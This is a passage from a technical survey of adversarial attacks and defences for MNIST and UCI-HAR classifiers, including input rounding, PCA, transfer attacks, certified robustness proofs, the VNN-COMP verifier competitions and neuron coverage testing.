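Rounding pixel values helps on MNIST because most pixels are almost white or almost black. The simplest version rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can darken a white pixel from 0 to 0.1 or fade a black one from 1 to 0.9, but rounding undoes both changes before the image reaches the classifier. Only pixels with an original value between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε can cross the cut. These are the greys from 0.4 to 0.6 at ε = 0.1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 at ε = 0.3, and they lie mostly along the edges of the strokes.

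The effect of rounding pixel values depends on the number of grey levels. Hummel and colleagues attacked MNIST images with allowed changes of 0.15, then rounded the attacked images to 16 grey levels, which recovered little accuracy. These levels are only about 0.07 apart, so a change of 0.15 still moves a pixel to a different level.

No defence can work at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every image in the test set into the same grey square. The classifier has to give this square a single label, so it will be right for at most about 11% of the images, the share of the most common digit. Mądry and colleagues pointed this out in response to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper had tested only the FGSM attack, which missed changes that anyone could construct by hand.

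To measure how much protection rounding gives, Schott and colleagues compared the defended network of Mądry and colleagues with an ordinary convolutional network (whose filters scan small patches of the image) and a similar network that rounds its inputs at 0.5. They also tested two versions of their own design, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which trains a separate model to draw each digit and gives a new image the label of the model that accounts for it best. The figures below are accuracies after the most successful of many attacks on each image.

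| Network | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolutional | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Convolutional, rounded inputs | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Trained against PGD | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded inputs | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding raises accuracy under L∞ attack from 0% to 64% without adversarial training. Both the rounding network and the one trained against PGD misread the median image only after an L∞ change of 0.34. Schott and colleagues concluded that the best defence of the time performed "not much better than simple input binarization". That seems a little harsh, since a gap of 24 percentage points remains at the limit on changes used in training. But the gap depends heavily on that limit. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply just beyond 0.3, and at 0.35 the rounding version of ABS is well ahead.

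A result from Mądry and colleagues appears to conflict with this. They also built the features they had found, including the thresholds, into a network by hand, and PGD then fooled it on every test image. The kind of threshold may explain the difference. A filter of the form max(0, αv − β) removes changes to pale pixels but passes on changes to dark ones, whereas rounding removes both. Rounding also leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, so some of its 64% could be due to damaging changes being harder to find. Schott and colleagues tried to allow for this by using approximate gradients and attacks that need no gradient.

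Thresholds don't protect against every kind of change, as the table's other columns show. An attacker who may turn a few pixels from white to black can push them across any threshold. The network trained against PGD was the weakest here. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on the median image, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Its weakness under L2 had gone unnoticed because gradient attacks are bad at finding it. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5. At an L2 budget of 1.5, gradient attacks left the network's accuracy at 88% or more, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers, cut it to 37%.

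Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until the network trained against PGD was at least 90% confident that it saw a particular digit. The resulting pictures were unrecognisable. ABS did not give confident answers to such pictures, and the changes that fooled it often made a digit look like a mixture of two. But its design makes gradients hard to compute, which Schott and colleagues acknowledged might give it an unfair advantage. ABS was also slow, and in a first trial on colour photographs it reached only 54% accuracy before any attack.

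### Changes that alter the digit itself

Requiring a classifier to give the original label to every image within the perturbation limit makes sense only if all of those images still show the original digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

Their program takes a digit and looks for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changes the original towards that image as far as the perturbation limit allows. The researchers ran it on 100 random test images per norm. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

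| Change allowed | Made by the program | Made by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All of the people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digit images. When the program could change any pixel completely but had to change as few as possible, it succeeded for 55 images, changing about 26 pixels on average.

These numbers undermine the standard test at ε = 0.3. For 21% of the digits, a permitted change makes people see a different digit. A classifier that always gave the same label as people would change its answer too, and the test would count that as an error. It could therefore score no higher than about 79%, well below the 88% of the network trained against PGD. The 21% comes from only 100 images and is uncertain by about eight points either way, but even at the low end this classifier would score no better than the trained network.

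Tramèr and colleagues showed the problem most clearly with a network that another group had certified at ε = 0.4. That group had proved that the network keeps the original label on 87% of the test images under any change within that limit. On the program's 100 altered images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images.

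Training networks to be more robust in the usual sense made this kind of error more common. Among the images that people relabelled after a change of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, and a network trained against PGD gave it for none. That comparison used few images, but the trend was the same across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the relabelled images than an ordinary network.

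Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can ignore such changes and still read the ordinary test digits almost perfectly because MNIST is so clean. The digits are centred and upright, so shapes halfway between two digits are rare, and a network can tell them apart using crude clues. For example, the number of dark pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so after changes of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to people's judgement, but those trained to resist large changes still matched it less well than an undefended network did.

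A better measure of distance would solve the problem if one existed. It would have to rank every image of a 3 as closer to any given 3 than every image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with the measure could label a new image by finding its nearest labeled example. Researchers can avoid the worst cases by choosing smaller budgets, but the papers from 2025 and 2026 mentioned above still use 0.3. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* also allows L2 changes of up to 4 in two of its attacks. Mądry and colleagues had published examples of digits altered by that much and said that people could misread them too.

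### The same defence on digits and motion data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues ran the same attack and defence on both MNIST and UCI-HAR, so one can check whether a result on digits also holds for motion data.

The defence reduces how many numbers the classifier receives for each example. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that ranks directions by how much the training data vary along them. Each direction is a weighted mixture of all the pixels or features. The defender keeps the top k directions, describes every example by its position along them, and trains a new classifier on those k numbers.

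Removing directions along which the data vary little might make a linear classifier harder to attack, because the classifier can give those directions large weights. Suppose the data vary by about 1 along one direction and by about 0.01 along another. If the first has a weight of 1, the second needs a weight of 100 to have as much influence on the score. An attacker who changes the input by 0.05 along the first direction then shifts the score by 0.05, but the same change along the second shifts it by 5. Removing the second direction prevents that larger shift, though the classifier loses the information it carried. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on MNIST gave large weights to many directions with little variation.

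A linear classifier is also convenient to attack, because a formula gives the smallest damaging change. If label i has the score sᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and the classifier picks the highest score, then the L2 distance at which a wrong label t catches up with the correct label y is

( s_y(x) − s_t(x) ) / ‖w_y − w_t‖₂.

The attacker chooses the t with the smallest distance, so weak attacks do not distort the comparison between the datasets. In the results below, the attacker took the defence into account.

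| | MNIST | UCI-HAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs before and after | 784 → 80 | 561 → 70 |
| Accuracy without attack | 91.52% → 90.64% | 96.67% → 94.37% |
| Attack success at an L2 budget of 0.5 | 99.04% → 19.75% | 77.3% → 48.3% |
| Change needed for 60% errors | about 6 times larger | 1.5 times larger |

On both datasets, the defence forces the attacker to make larger changes. But it multiplies the necessary change by about 6 on MNIST and by only 1.5 on UCI-HAR, and it costs more accuracy on the motion data. The loss of 2.3 percentage points there means about 68 additional errors among the 2,947 test windows, raising the error rate from 3.3% to 5.6%. On MNIST the loss is 0.88 points. (The paper's summary of results puts it at 0.22%, which does not fit its own accuracy figures.)

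Bhagoji and colleagues overstate the UCI-HAR result. To make the classifier wrong 90% of the time, the attacker needs an L2 change of 0.65 without the defence and 0.93 with it. This is an increase by a factor of about 1.4, but they call it twofold. They also conclude that the defence does not depend on the particular structure of MNIST. The experiment supports this for the direction of the effect, but a prediction of its size on UCI-HAR based on MNIST would have been wrong by a factor of four.

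The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that MNIST has many nearly useless inputs. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of its 784 directions together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation, because pixels near the border are almost always white. The creators of UCI-HAR chose its 561 features to summarize movement, so fewer of them may be useless. Adding useless features to the motion data or cropping the digits would test this guess.

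The choice of classifier mattered as much as the choice of dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST with a small, fully connected neural network. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, keeping 40 directions multiplied the necessary change by only 1.7. The defence helped a convolutional network only marginally. The team did not test either network on UCI-HAR, so the factor of 1.5 applies only to a linear classifier.

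Much of the sixfold gain seems to come from how fragile the linear classifier was to begin with. An L2 change of 0.16 made it misread half of the test digits, and the defence raised this to 0.95. In the tests by Schott and colleagues, the ordinary convolutional network needed a median change of 1.1 with no defence. The two experiments used different attacks, and the true figure for the convolutional network could be lower, but the defended linear classifier was not unusually robust.

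Carlini and Wagner came to the same conclusion when they retested the defence. They rebuilt the small network of Bhagoji and colleagues and trained 26 versions of it, keeping between 9 and 784 directions. The best version kept 25 and was nearly three times as robust as the one that kept all 784, but it was still less robust and less accurate than almost any ordinary convolutional network. They also trained a convolutional network on digits reduced to a few directions and turned back into images, and it was no more robust than one trained on the original images. They did not test UCI-HAR. Its 561 features have no spatial layout for a convolutional network to use, so the modest gain there might survive a change of classifier.

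The white borders of MNIST had misled other researchers too. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed detecting attacked images by their unusual values along the low-ranked directions. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this works on MNIST if the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection, because typical attacks leave faint marks on the border, where real digits have none. But an attacker who leaves the low-ranked directions unchanged escapes detection, and on colour photographs there was no difference to detect. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, and warned against testing defences on MNIST alone.

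### Attacks that carry over between motion classifiers

The attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker knows the classifier's weights. An attacker who doesn't can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the altered inputs also fool the real target. The tendency of altered inputs to fool more than one classifier is called transferability. These attacks are usually weaker. For example, Mądry and colleagues challenged others to attack their MNIST network. While the weights were secret, the best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. After the weights were released, the best attack reduced it to 88.00%.

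Not knowing about the defence can handicap an attacker even more. Bhagoji and colleagues tested an attacker who worked from an undefended copy of the linear classifier for MNIST. Reducing the number of inputs to 80 cut the attack's success from 100% to 3.4% at an L2 budget of 1.0. At a misclassification rate of 60%, the defence multiplied the necessary change by 25 for this attacker and by 6 for one who knew about the defence. The 25-fold increase therefore reflects the attacker's ignorance more than the classifier's robustness.

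In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) studied transfer in motion data more broadly than is possible with images. A motion classifier may have been trained on different people than the attacker's substitute, or on a sensor worn on another part of the body. Sah and Ghasemzadeh therefore tested transfer between types of classifier, between people, between sensor positions and between datasets. UCI-HAR alone could not support all of these tests, because its volunteers all wore the phone at the waist.

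They generated the altered inputs with FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack and two other methods. In some experiments any wrong answer counted as a success, and such attacks transferred well in most cases. In others the attacker had to produce one particular wrong activity, and the success rate ranged from 0% to 80%. The second task is harder by nature. With six activities, as in UCI-HAR, there are five ways to be wrong but only one way to be wrong as planned. To produce a chosen activity ȳ, FGSM steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label:

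x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, ȳ)).

How well this transfers depends on whether the two classifiers have similar ideas of what ȳ looks like.

Attacks transferred much less well between two classifiers as their training data became less alike. An attacker who trains a substitute on public recordings therefore has the best chance against a product whose users wear the same kind of sensor in the same place. The official UCI-HAR split comes close to these conditions, since its training and test groups differ only in the people recorded. A transfer attack that succeeds there may be much less effective against a watch worn on the wrist.

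The success rates also don't reflect the difficulty of getting the altered numbers into the classifier. Moving the phone can't change computed features one by one, so the attacker has to insert the altered values another way, for instance through software between the sensor and the program that reads it.

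## Proofs that no small change can alter the answer

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because nobody can try every change. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only go up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ altered images, a number with 237 digits.

A certificate covers every permitted change to an image, so no later attack within the budget can overturn it. Wong and Kolter developed their method because defences without proofs kept failing. They noted that other researchers had broken many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before its reviewers had finished.

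### The set of reachable outputs

The method applies to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, ẑ), so it outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. The last layer produces one score for each label, ten for a digit or six for a motion window, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Writing f(x) for these scores, the outputs that an attacker can reach from x form the set

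Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The classifier is robust at x if the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the set of outputs that small changes to x can produce. This is hard to check directly because every ReLU has a kink at zero, and the number of kinks grows with each layer. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose the set in a larger, convex one with flat sides, where the worst point is easier to find. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does in the original set, so the classifier is robust at x. If another label scores higher somewhere in the larger set, the check is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any real image.

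They build the larger set one unit at a time. Suppose a unit's sum ẑ must lie between ℓ and u. If both limits are positive, the unit passes ẑ on unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs 0. If the range includes zero, the method replaces the kinked line with a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

For a unit with ℓ = −1 and u = 2, the last condition becomes z ≤ 2(ẑ + 1)/3. At ẑ = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 2/3. At ẑ = −1 and ẑ = 2, it allows only the true outputs, 0 and 2.

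Suppose the correct label leads a rival by 1 + z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of two units that both receive this same ẑ. The two outputs are always equal, so the true lead is always 1. The relaxation treats the units separately and allows z₁ to be 0 while z₂ is 2/3. The lead is then still 1/3, so the method certifies the answer. If the true lead were 0.5, the relaxation would allow a lead of −1/6, and the method would not certify the answer even though no change could alter it.

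### A bound from one backward pass

Finding the smallest lead in the larger set is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Each digit requires nine linear programs, one for every wrong label, and each motion window requires five. Solving them all exactly for every training example would take far too long.

Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid this. Every linear program has a related problem called its dual, and here any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the smallest lead. That solution can even be a guess, though a bad guess gives a weak bound.

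The two units show how this works. Since z₁ is at least 0 and at least ẑ, it is also at least wẑ for any w between 0 and 1. Combining this with the upper limit on z₂ gives

1 + z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1 + wẑ − 2(ẑ + 1)/3 = 1/3 + (w − 2/3)ẑ.

With w = 0, the lead could be as low as −1, when ẑ = 2. With w = 1, it is at least 0. With w = 2/3, ẑ cancels and the lead is at least 1/3, which is the exact minimum over the relaxed set. Wong and Kolter always set w to u/(u − ℓ), which is 2/3 for these units. Other values can give a better bound in a larger network, but this one is always valid and needs no search.

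For a whole network, the program works backwards from the lead to the input, much as training passes gradients backwards, and replaces each kinked unit with a straight line. The result has the form

lead ≥ (v·x + c) − ε(|v₁| + … + |v_d|) − s.

Here v and c are the weights and constant of the resulting linear function of the input. The middle term is the most an attacker can lower a weighted sum by under an L∞ budget. The last term, s, accounts for the slack in the triangles and is zero if no unit's range includes zero.

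The program also needs ℓ and u for every unit. In the first layer, their exact values are the unit's sum for the unaltered input, minus and plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The program then applies the same kind of bound to the units in each later layer in turn. This requires roughly one pass through the network for every number in the input (784 for MNIST and 561 for UCI-HAR), plus one for every unit whose range includes zero. Wong and Kolter called this step completely infeasible for ImageNet.

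Another method, now called interval bound propagation, needs much less computation because it keeps only each unit's range and ignores how the units are connected. In the example, it would allow z₁ to be 0 while z₂ is 2, giving a lead of −1. Wong and Kolter tried such ranges on a small random network whose score could actually vary only from 1.81 to 1.85. They got limits of −11.68 and 13.47, which they called "essentially vacuous".

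### Training on the bound

The method proves little about networks trained in the usual way. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it could not certify a single image for such a network. Wong and Kolter therefore trained networks on the bound itself. For each training example, the program computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each wrong label, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss calculated from those bounds. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas training against projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack, lowers the loss only for the altered images that the attack finds.

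Training on the bound also changes the network in ways that make proofs easier. In the MNIST network, few units still had ranges that included zero, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were always off. Training took about five hours on one graphics card and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as usual. It sometimes got stuck unless ε started at 0.05 and rose gradually to 0.1.

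| Dataset and training | ε | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | Proven upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, usual | 0.1 | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, on the bound | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| UCI-HAR, usual | 0.05 | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| UCI-HAR, on the bound | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The robust error of the MNIST network trained on the bound is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%, which leaves 171 of the 10,000 test images undecided. For UCI-HAR the gap is only 0.38 percentage points, or about 11 of the 2,947 windows in the official test set.

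Wong and Kolter don't state how many windows they tested, but another of their results suggests that they used the official test set. At ε = 1, an attacker can make all windows identical, so the best a classifier can do is give them all the most common label. Their classifier got 81.80% wrong at this ε. Labelling every window in the official test set as lying down, which is correct for 537 of them, gives almost exactly the same error rate.

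The UCI-HAR bound is probably so tight because the network has only one hidden layer, of 500 units, which keeps looseness from building up across layers. The bound stayed tight at larger budgets. At ε = 0.1, for example, the error was 36.62% under the one-step attack FGSM, and the proven bound was 37.09%. The three image networks were deeper and had wider gaps between the error under PGD and the proven bound: 1.7 points on MNIST, 2.9 on Fashion-MNIST and about 7 on photographs of house numbers, even though the budget for the house numbers was only 0.01.

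The UCI-HAR network has a narrow gap between attack and proof, but it still fails on more than one window in five under attack, and robust training added about 84 mistakes on unaltered windows. A better proof method could certify at most about 11 more windows, so any large improvement would have to come from a better network or better features. The training run also matters. In a second set of results for the same kind of network and budget, Wong and Kolter report an ordinary error of 9.20% and a bound of 22.80%, which differs from the first bound by more than the gap between attack and proof.

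### Certificates for inputs in use

A classifier in use receives inputs without labels, so Wong and Kolter suggest checking whether the predicted label, rather than the correct one, is safe. If no change within ε can alter the prediction for an input, then that input can't be an altered version of one that the classifier would have got right, provided the attacker stayed within ε. A program that flags every other input will never miss such an attack, but it will raise false alarms. Based on the figures in the table, it would flag 4% to 5.8% of ordinary digits and 14% to 22% of ordinary motion windows.

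Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used such proofs to filter inputs in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. For each input, they computed the largest L∞ distance within which they could prove that the answer would not change. This distance was usually much larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified or attacked ones. On an MNIST network, rejecting every input with a distance below 0.01 removed 75% of ordinary mistakes, 95% of the FGSM examples made at ε = 0.1 and all those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 3% of correctly classified digits.

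However, these attacks were not designed to evade the filter. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary between two labels, where the distance is bound to be small. An attacker who knew about the filter could go further past the boundary. The FGSM examples offer some evidence of this, since those made with the larger budget had larger distances.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier gives a definite answer for every image if it has enough time. One way to build one is to describe each ReLU with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

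z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ua, z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces the output to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces the output to equal ẑ, so the conditions describe the kinked line exactly. If a could be a fraction, the conditions would describe the triangle again. For example, for the unit with limits of −1 and 2, setting a to 1/3 allows an output of 2/3 at ẑ = 0.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) verifies networks by solving mixed-integer programs, which are optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each image, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none, and it can also find the smallest change that causes an error. According to *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019), the method ran about a thousand times faster than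 earlier exact methods. For one MNIST network, the researchers found adversarial examples for around 4% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, which gives the network's exact robust error.

The running time depends mainly on how many units have ranges that include zero. Each of these can be on or off, so 10 of them give 1,024 combinations and 100 give about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. To get exact answers in a reasonable time, Liu and colleagues had to train a network of only about 100 units, which had 95.82% accuracy on MNIST. Each check took 11 seconds on average, and finding the distance for one image took eight or nine checks. For a small convolutional network, they had no exact answer after several days.

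Small inputs help limit the number of on/off combinations, which is a practical reason to keep using them. Image size affects this number indirectly, because larger images usually need larger networks. Larger images also give the attacker more numbers to change, which widens the range of each unit and leaves more units that could be either on or off.

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with exact search. They begin with a relaxation and stop if it proves that the answer can't change. Otherwise, they split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off, and bound each case separately. In the two-unit example with a true lead of 0.5, splitting at ẑ = 0 gives z₁ = z₂ in both cases, so the lead is 0.5 throughout and the proof succeeds.

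### Certified results on MNIST in 2026

The most successful certified training methods are now based on interval bounds, the crude ranges that Wong and Kolter dismissed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) call this perhaps surprising in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, because interval bounds are comparatively loose. But a bound that is loose on an ordinary network can be useful on a network trained to suit it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites evidence that tighter relaxations make the training loss less smooth, which makes good weights harder to find.

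Recent methods mix this upper bound with an attack during training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (loss from the interval bound) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked images),

with α between 0 and 1. The mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss. That does no harm to the final certificates, because a separate verifier proves them after training. The choice of α and other settings does affect how accurate the network is on unaltered images, and more provable robustness usually means more ordinary mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole ranges of settings for each method. They concluded that progress in recent years had been smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at large budgets. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the leading methods nearly tie, probably because they are close to the best that this kind of training can achieve.

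*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) introduces a relaxation that uses both curved and flat limits. It compares the relaxation with α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3 and tested at ε = 0.2. The figures below are accuracies on the same 300 test images.

| Training method | No attack | Proved, new relaxation | Proved, α,β-CROWN | Under PGD |
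| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 99.00% | 83.33% | 81.67% | 86.00% |
| Intervals and linear bounds | 97.67% | 88.33% | 87.33% | 90.00% |
| DeepPoly (linear bounds) | 98.00% | 88.00% | 86.67% | 90.33% |
| Dual bound, apparently Wong and Kolter's | 82.00% | 61.67% | 61.00% | 62.67% |

For each network, the new relaxation certifies two to five more images than α,β-CROWN, and three to eight images remain undecided. The network trained on the dual bound has one of the tightest results but by far the lowest accuracy, much like Wong and Kolter's network for UCI-HAR. None of these results is a record for MNIST, since the certified network that Tramèr and colleagues examined did about as well at twice this perturbation budget.

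How much a verifier can prove also depends on how the network was trained. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) used linear programs to certify two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1. It certified 88% of images for the network trained with that kind of bound, but only 42% for the one trained with semidefinite programming, a relaxation that takes more computation. The 42% may mostly reflect a mismatch between proof and training, so it is weak evidence that the second network is fragile. Semidefinite proofs would avoid the mismatch, but they took about 35 minutes for each wrong label. At nine wrong labels per image, the full test set would take about six years on the same server.

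The same paper gives one reason why MNIST allows such large budgets. It reports a separation of about 0.737 between MNIST training images of different classes, compared with 0.212 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Two images 0.737 apart can each change by 0.3 without becoming identical.

### The verification competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems in 30 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

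MNIST appears in three of the 30 sets:

- The CORA set uses networks trained on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10, with a time limit averaging 30 seconds per problem.
- The distribution-shift set joins an MNIST classifier to a second network that draws slanted versions of a digit, and asks whether the classifier reads all of them correctly.
- The ReluSplitter set takes old problems, some of them on MNIST, and makes them harder.

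Together these sets contain 372 problems, about a tenth of the total, and some of these problems use other data. UCI-HAR is not in the competition. The closest match is a set from the aerospace company Collins, in which networks use sensor readings taken over time to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the previous year's competition included the same three sets that use MNIST and also left out UCI-HAR.

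The ReluSplitter paper argues that many older problems are now either too easy or too hard to distinguish between verifiers. Its program rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units whose ranges include zero. This makes the proof harder without changing the classifier's robustness. MNIST is useful here as a source of test problems for verifiers, and the results provide little information about digit recognition.

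In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A deliberately simple tool, which tries a PGD attack and then a relaxation without branching, solved 1,551.

Larger image networks remain harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six networks for colour photographs, and it timed out on 2,994 of them. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it left 6.58% of images undecided on one network and 14.33% on a wider version. At ε = 8/255, the width made almost no difference, so network size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify.

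### What a certificate covers

Wong and Kolter's bound of 5.82% is proven only for the 10,000 MNIST test images. For new digits from the same mixture of writers, it is a statistical estimate, though the large number of images makes it fairly precise. The UCI-HAR bound is a much less reliable estimate for new people, because all the test windows come from nine volunteers.

A certificate covers only changes within the stated budget, measured in the stated norm. An L∞ certificate at ε = 0.1 covers all smaller budgets and also L2 changes of up to 0.1, because no single input value can change by more than the L2 distance. It doesn't cover shifted or tilted digits. For UCI-HAR, it covers every combination of the 561 feature values within the budget, including combinations that no movement could produce, so the proven error may overstate the error that physically possible attacks can cause.

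At large budgets, the guaranteed label can also be wrong, because some permitted changes turn one digit into another, as Tramèr and colleagues showed.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) certifies the network as the computer runs it. The network classified 98.40% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, and versions of the certificate proved robustness at a budget of 0.3 for between 95.17% and 95.40% of them. Certificates of this type normally use the L2 norm, where 0.3 is less than a third of the change needed to turn one white pixel black. If this one does, the result isn't comparable with those for an L∞ budget of 0.3.

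Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid adversarial example. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such mistakes. In the long run, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Despite these limits, people who build verifiers have a good argument for small test beds: on small networks, researchers can find out how far an attack falls short of the worst case. Matthias Hein, a computer scientist who tried the method of Tjeng and colleagues, told Matheson that provable bounds matter because attackers could break almost all traditional defences. Wong and Kolter's results leave 0.38% of the UCI-HAR windows and 1.71% of the MNIST images undecided. On the wider CIFAR-10 network, a much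 newer verifier still leaves 14.33% undecided, which can hide which of two defences is better when they differ by a few percentage points.

This argument supports using small problems, but they need not be MNIST or UCI-HAR. The competition also includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs and 300 units, and the properties to prove concern whole ranges of flight situations.

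## Software-testing experiments and the problem of impossible inputs

Proofs take too long for most large networks, so engineers also test networks, much as they test ordinary software. Each test covers only one input but needs only one run of the network. It is hard to decide when to stop testing. For ordinary programs, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of lines that ran at least once during testing, because a line that never ran could hide any mistake. Standards for car and aircraft software require a stricter measure, for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

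Code coverage provides almost no information about a neural network. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can run nearly every line of the program. Networks differ mainly in their weights, which are numbers rather than code.

Researchers have therefore looked for something to count inside the network. Berthier and colleagues describe tools with three parts: a coverage criterion that uses such a count to score the tests so far, a generator that makes new inputs meant to raise the score, and an oracle that checks the network's answer to each new input. Oracles are hard to build because nobody has labelled the new inputs. Most tools therefore make small changes to a labelled input and reuse its label, on the assumption that it still applies.

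### Neuron coverage

The first of these criteria, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons (its units) that at least one test activates:

NC = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test x) / (number of neurons).

Here out(n, x) is the neuron's output for the input x, often rescaled so that the smallest output in each layer is 0 and the largest is 1. The tester chooses the threshold t. Suppose a layer of five neurons gives these outputs for two images:

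| Neuron | Image A | Image B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

With t = 0.5, image A activates neurons 4 and 5, so coverage is 40%. Image B adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 60%. With t = 0, image A activates four of the five neurons, and image B adds nothing. Neuron 1 stays inactive at either threshold, so the generator would next search for an image that activates it.

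The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of tests. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of sets of 100 MNIST digits on a network with five hidden layers. Coverage was 96% at a threshold of 0, 61% at 0.2, 15% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.75.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats as a variant of statement coverage for ordinary programs. The tool gives the same input to several networks and alters it until they disagree, while trying to activate new neurons. Disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one network must be wrong. The entire MNIST test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks. These figures suggest that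 ordinary test sets leave parts of a network unexamined, but this is a problem only if inactive neurons hide errors as unused lines of code do.

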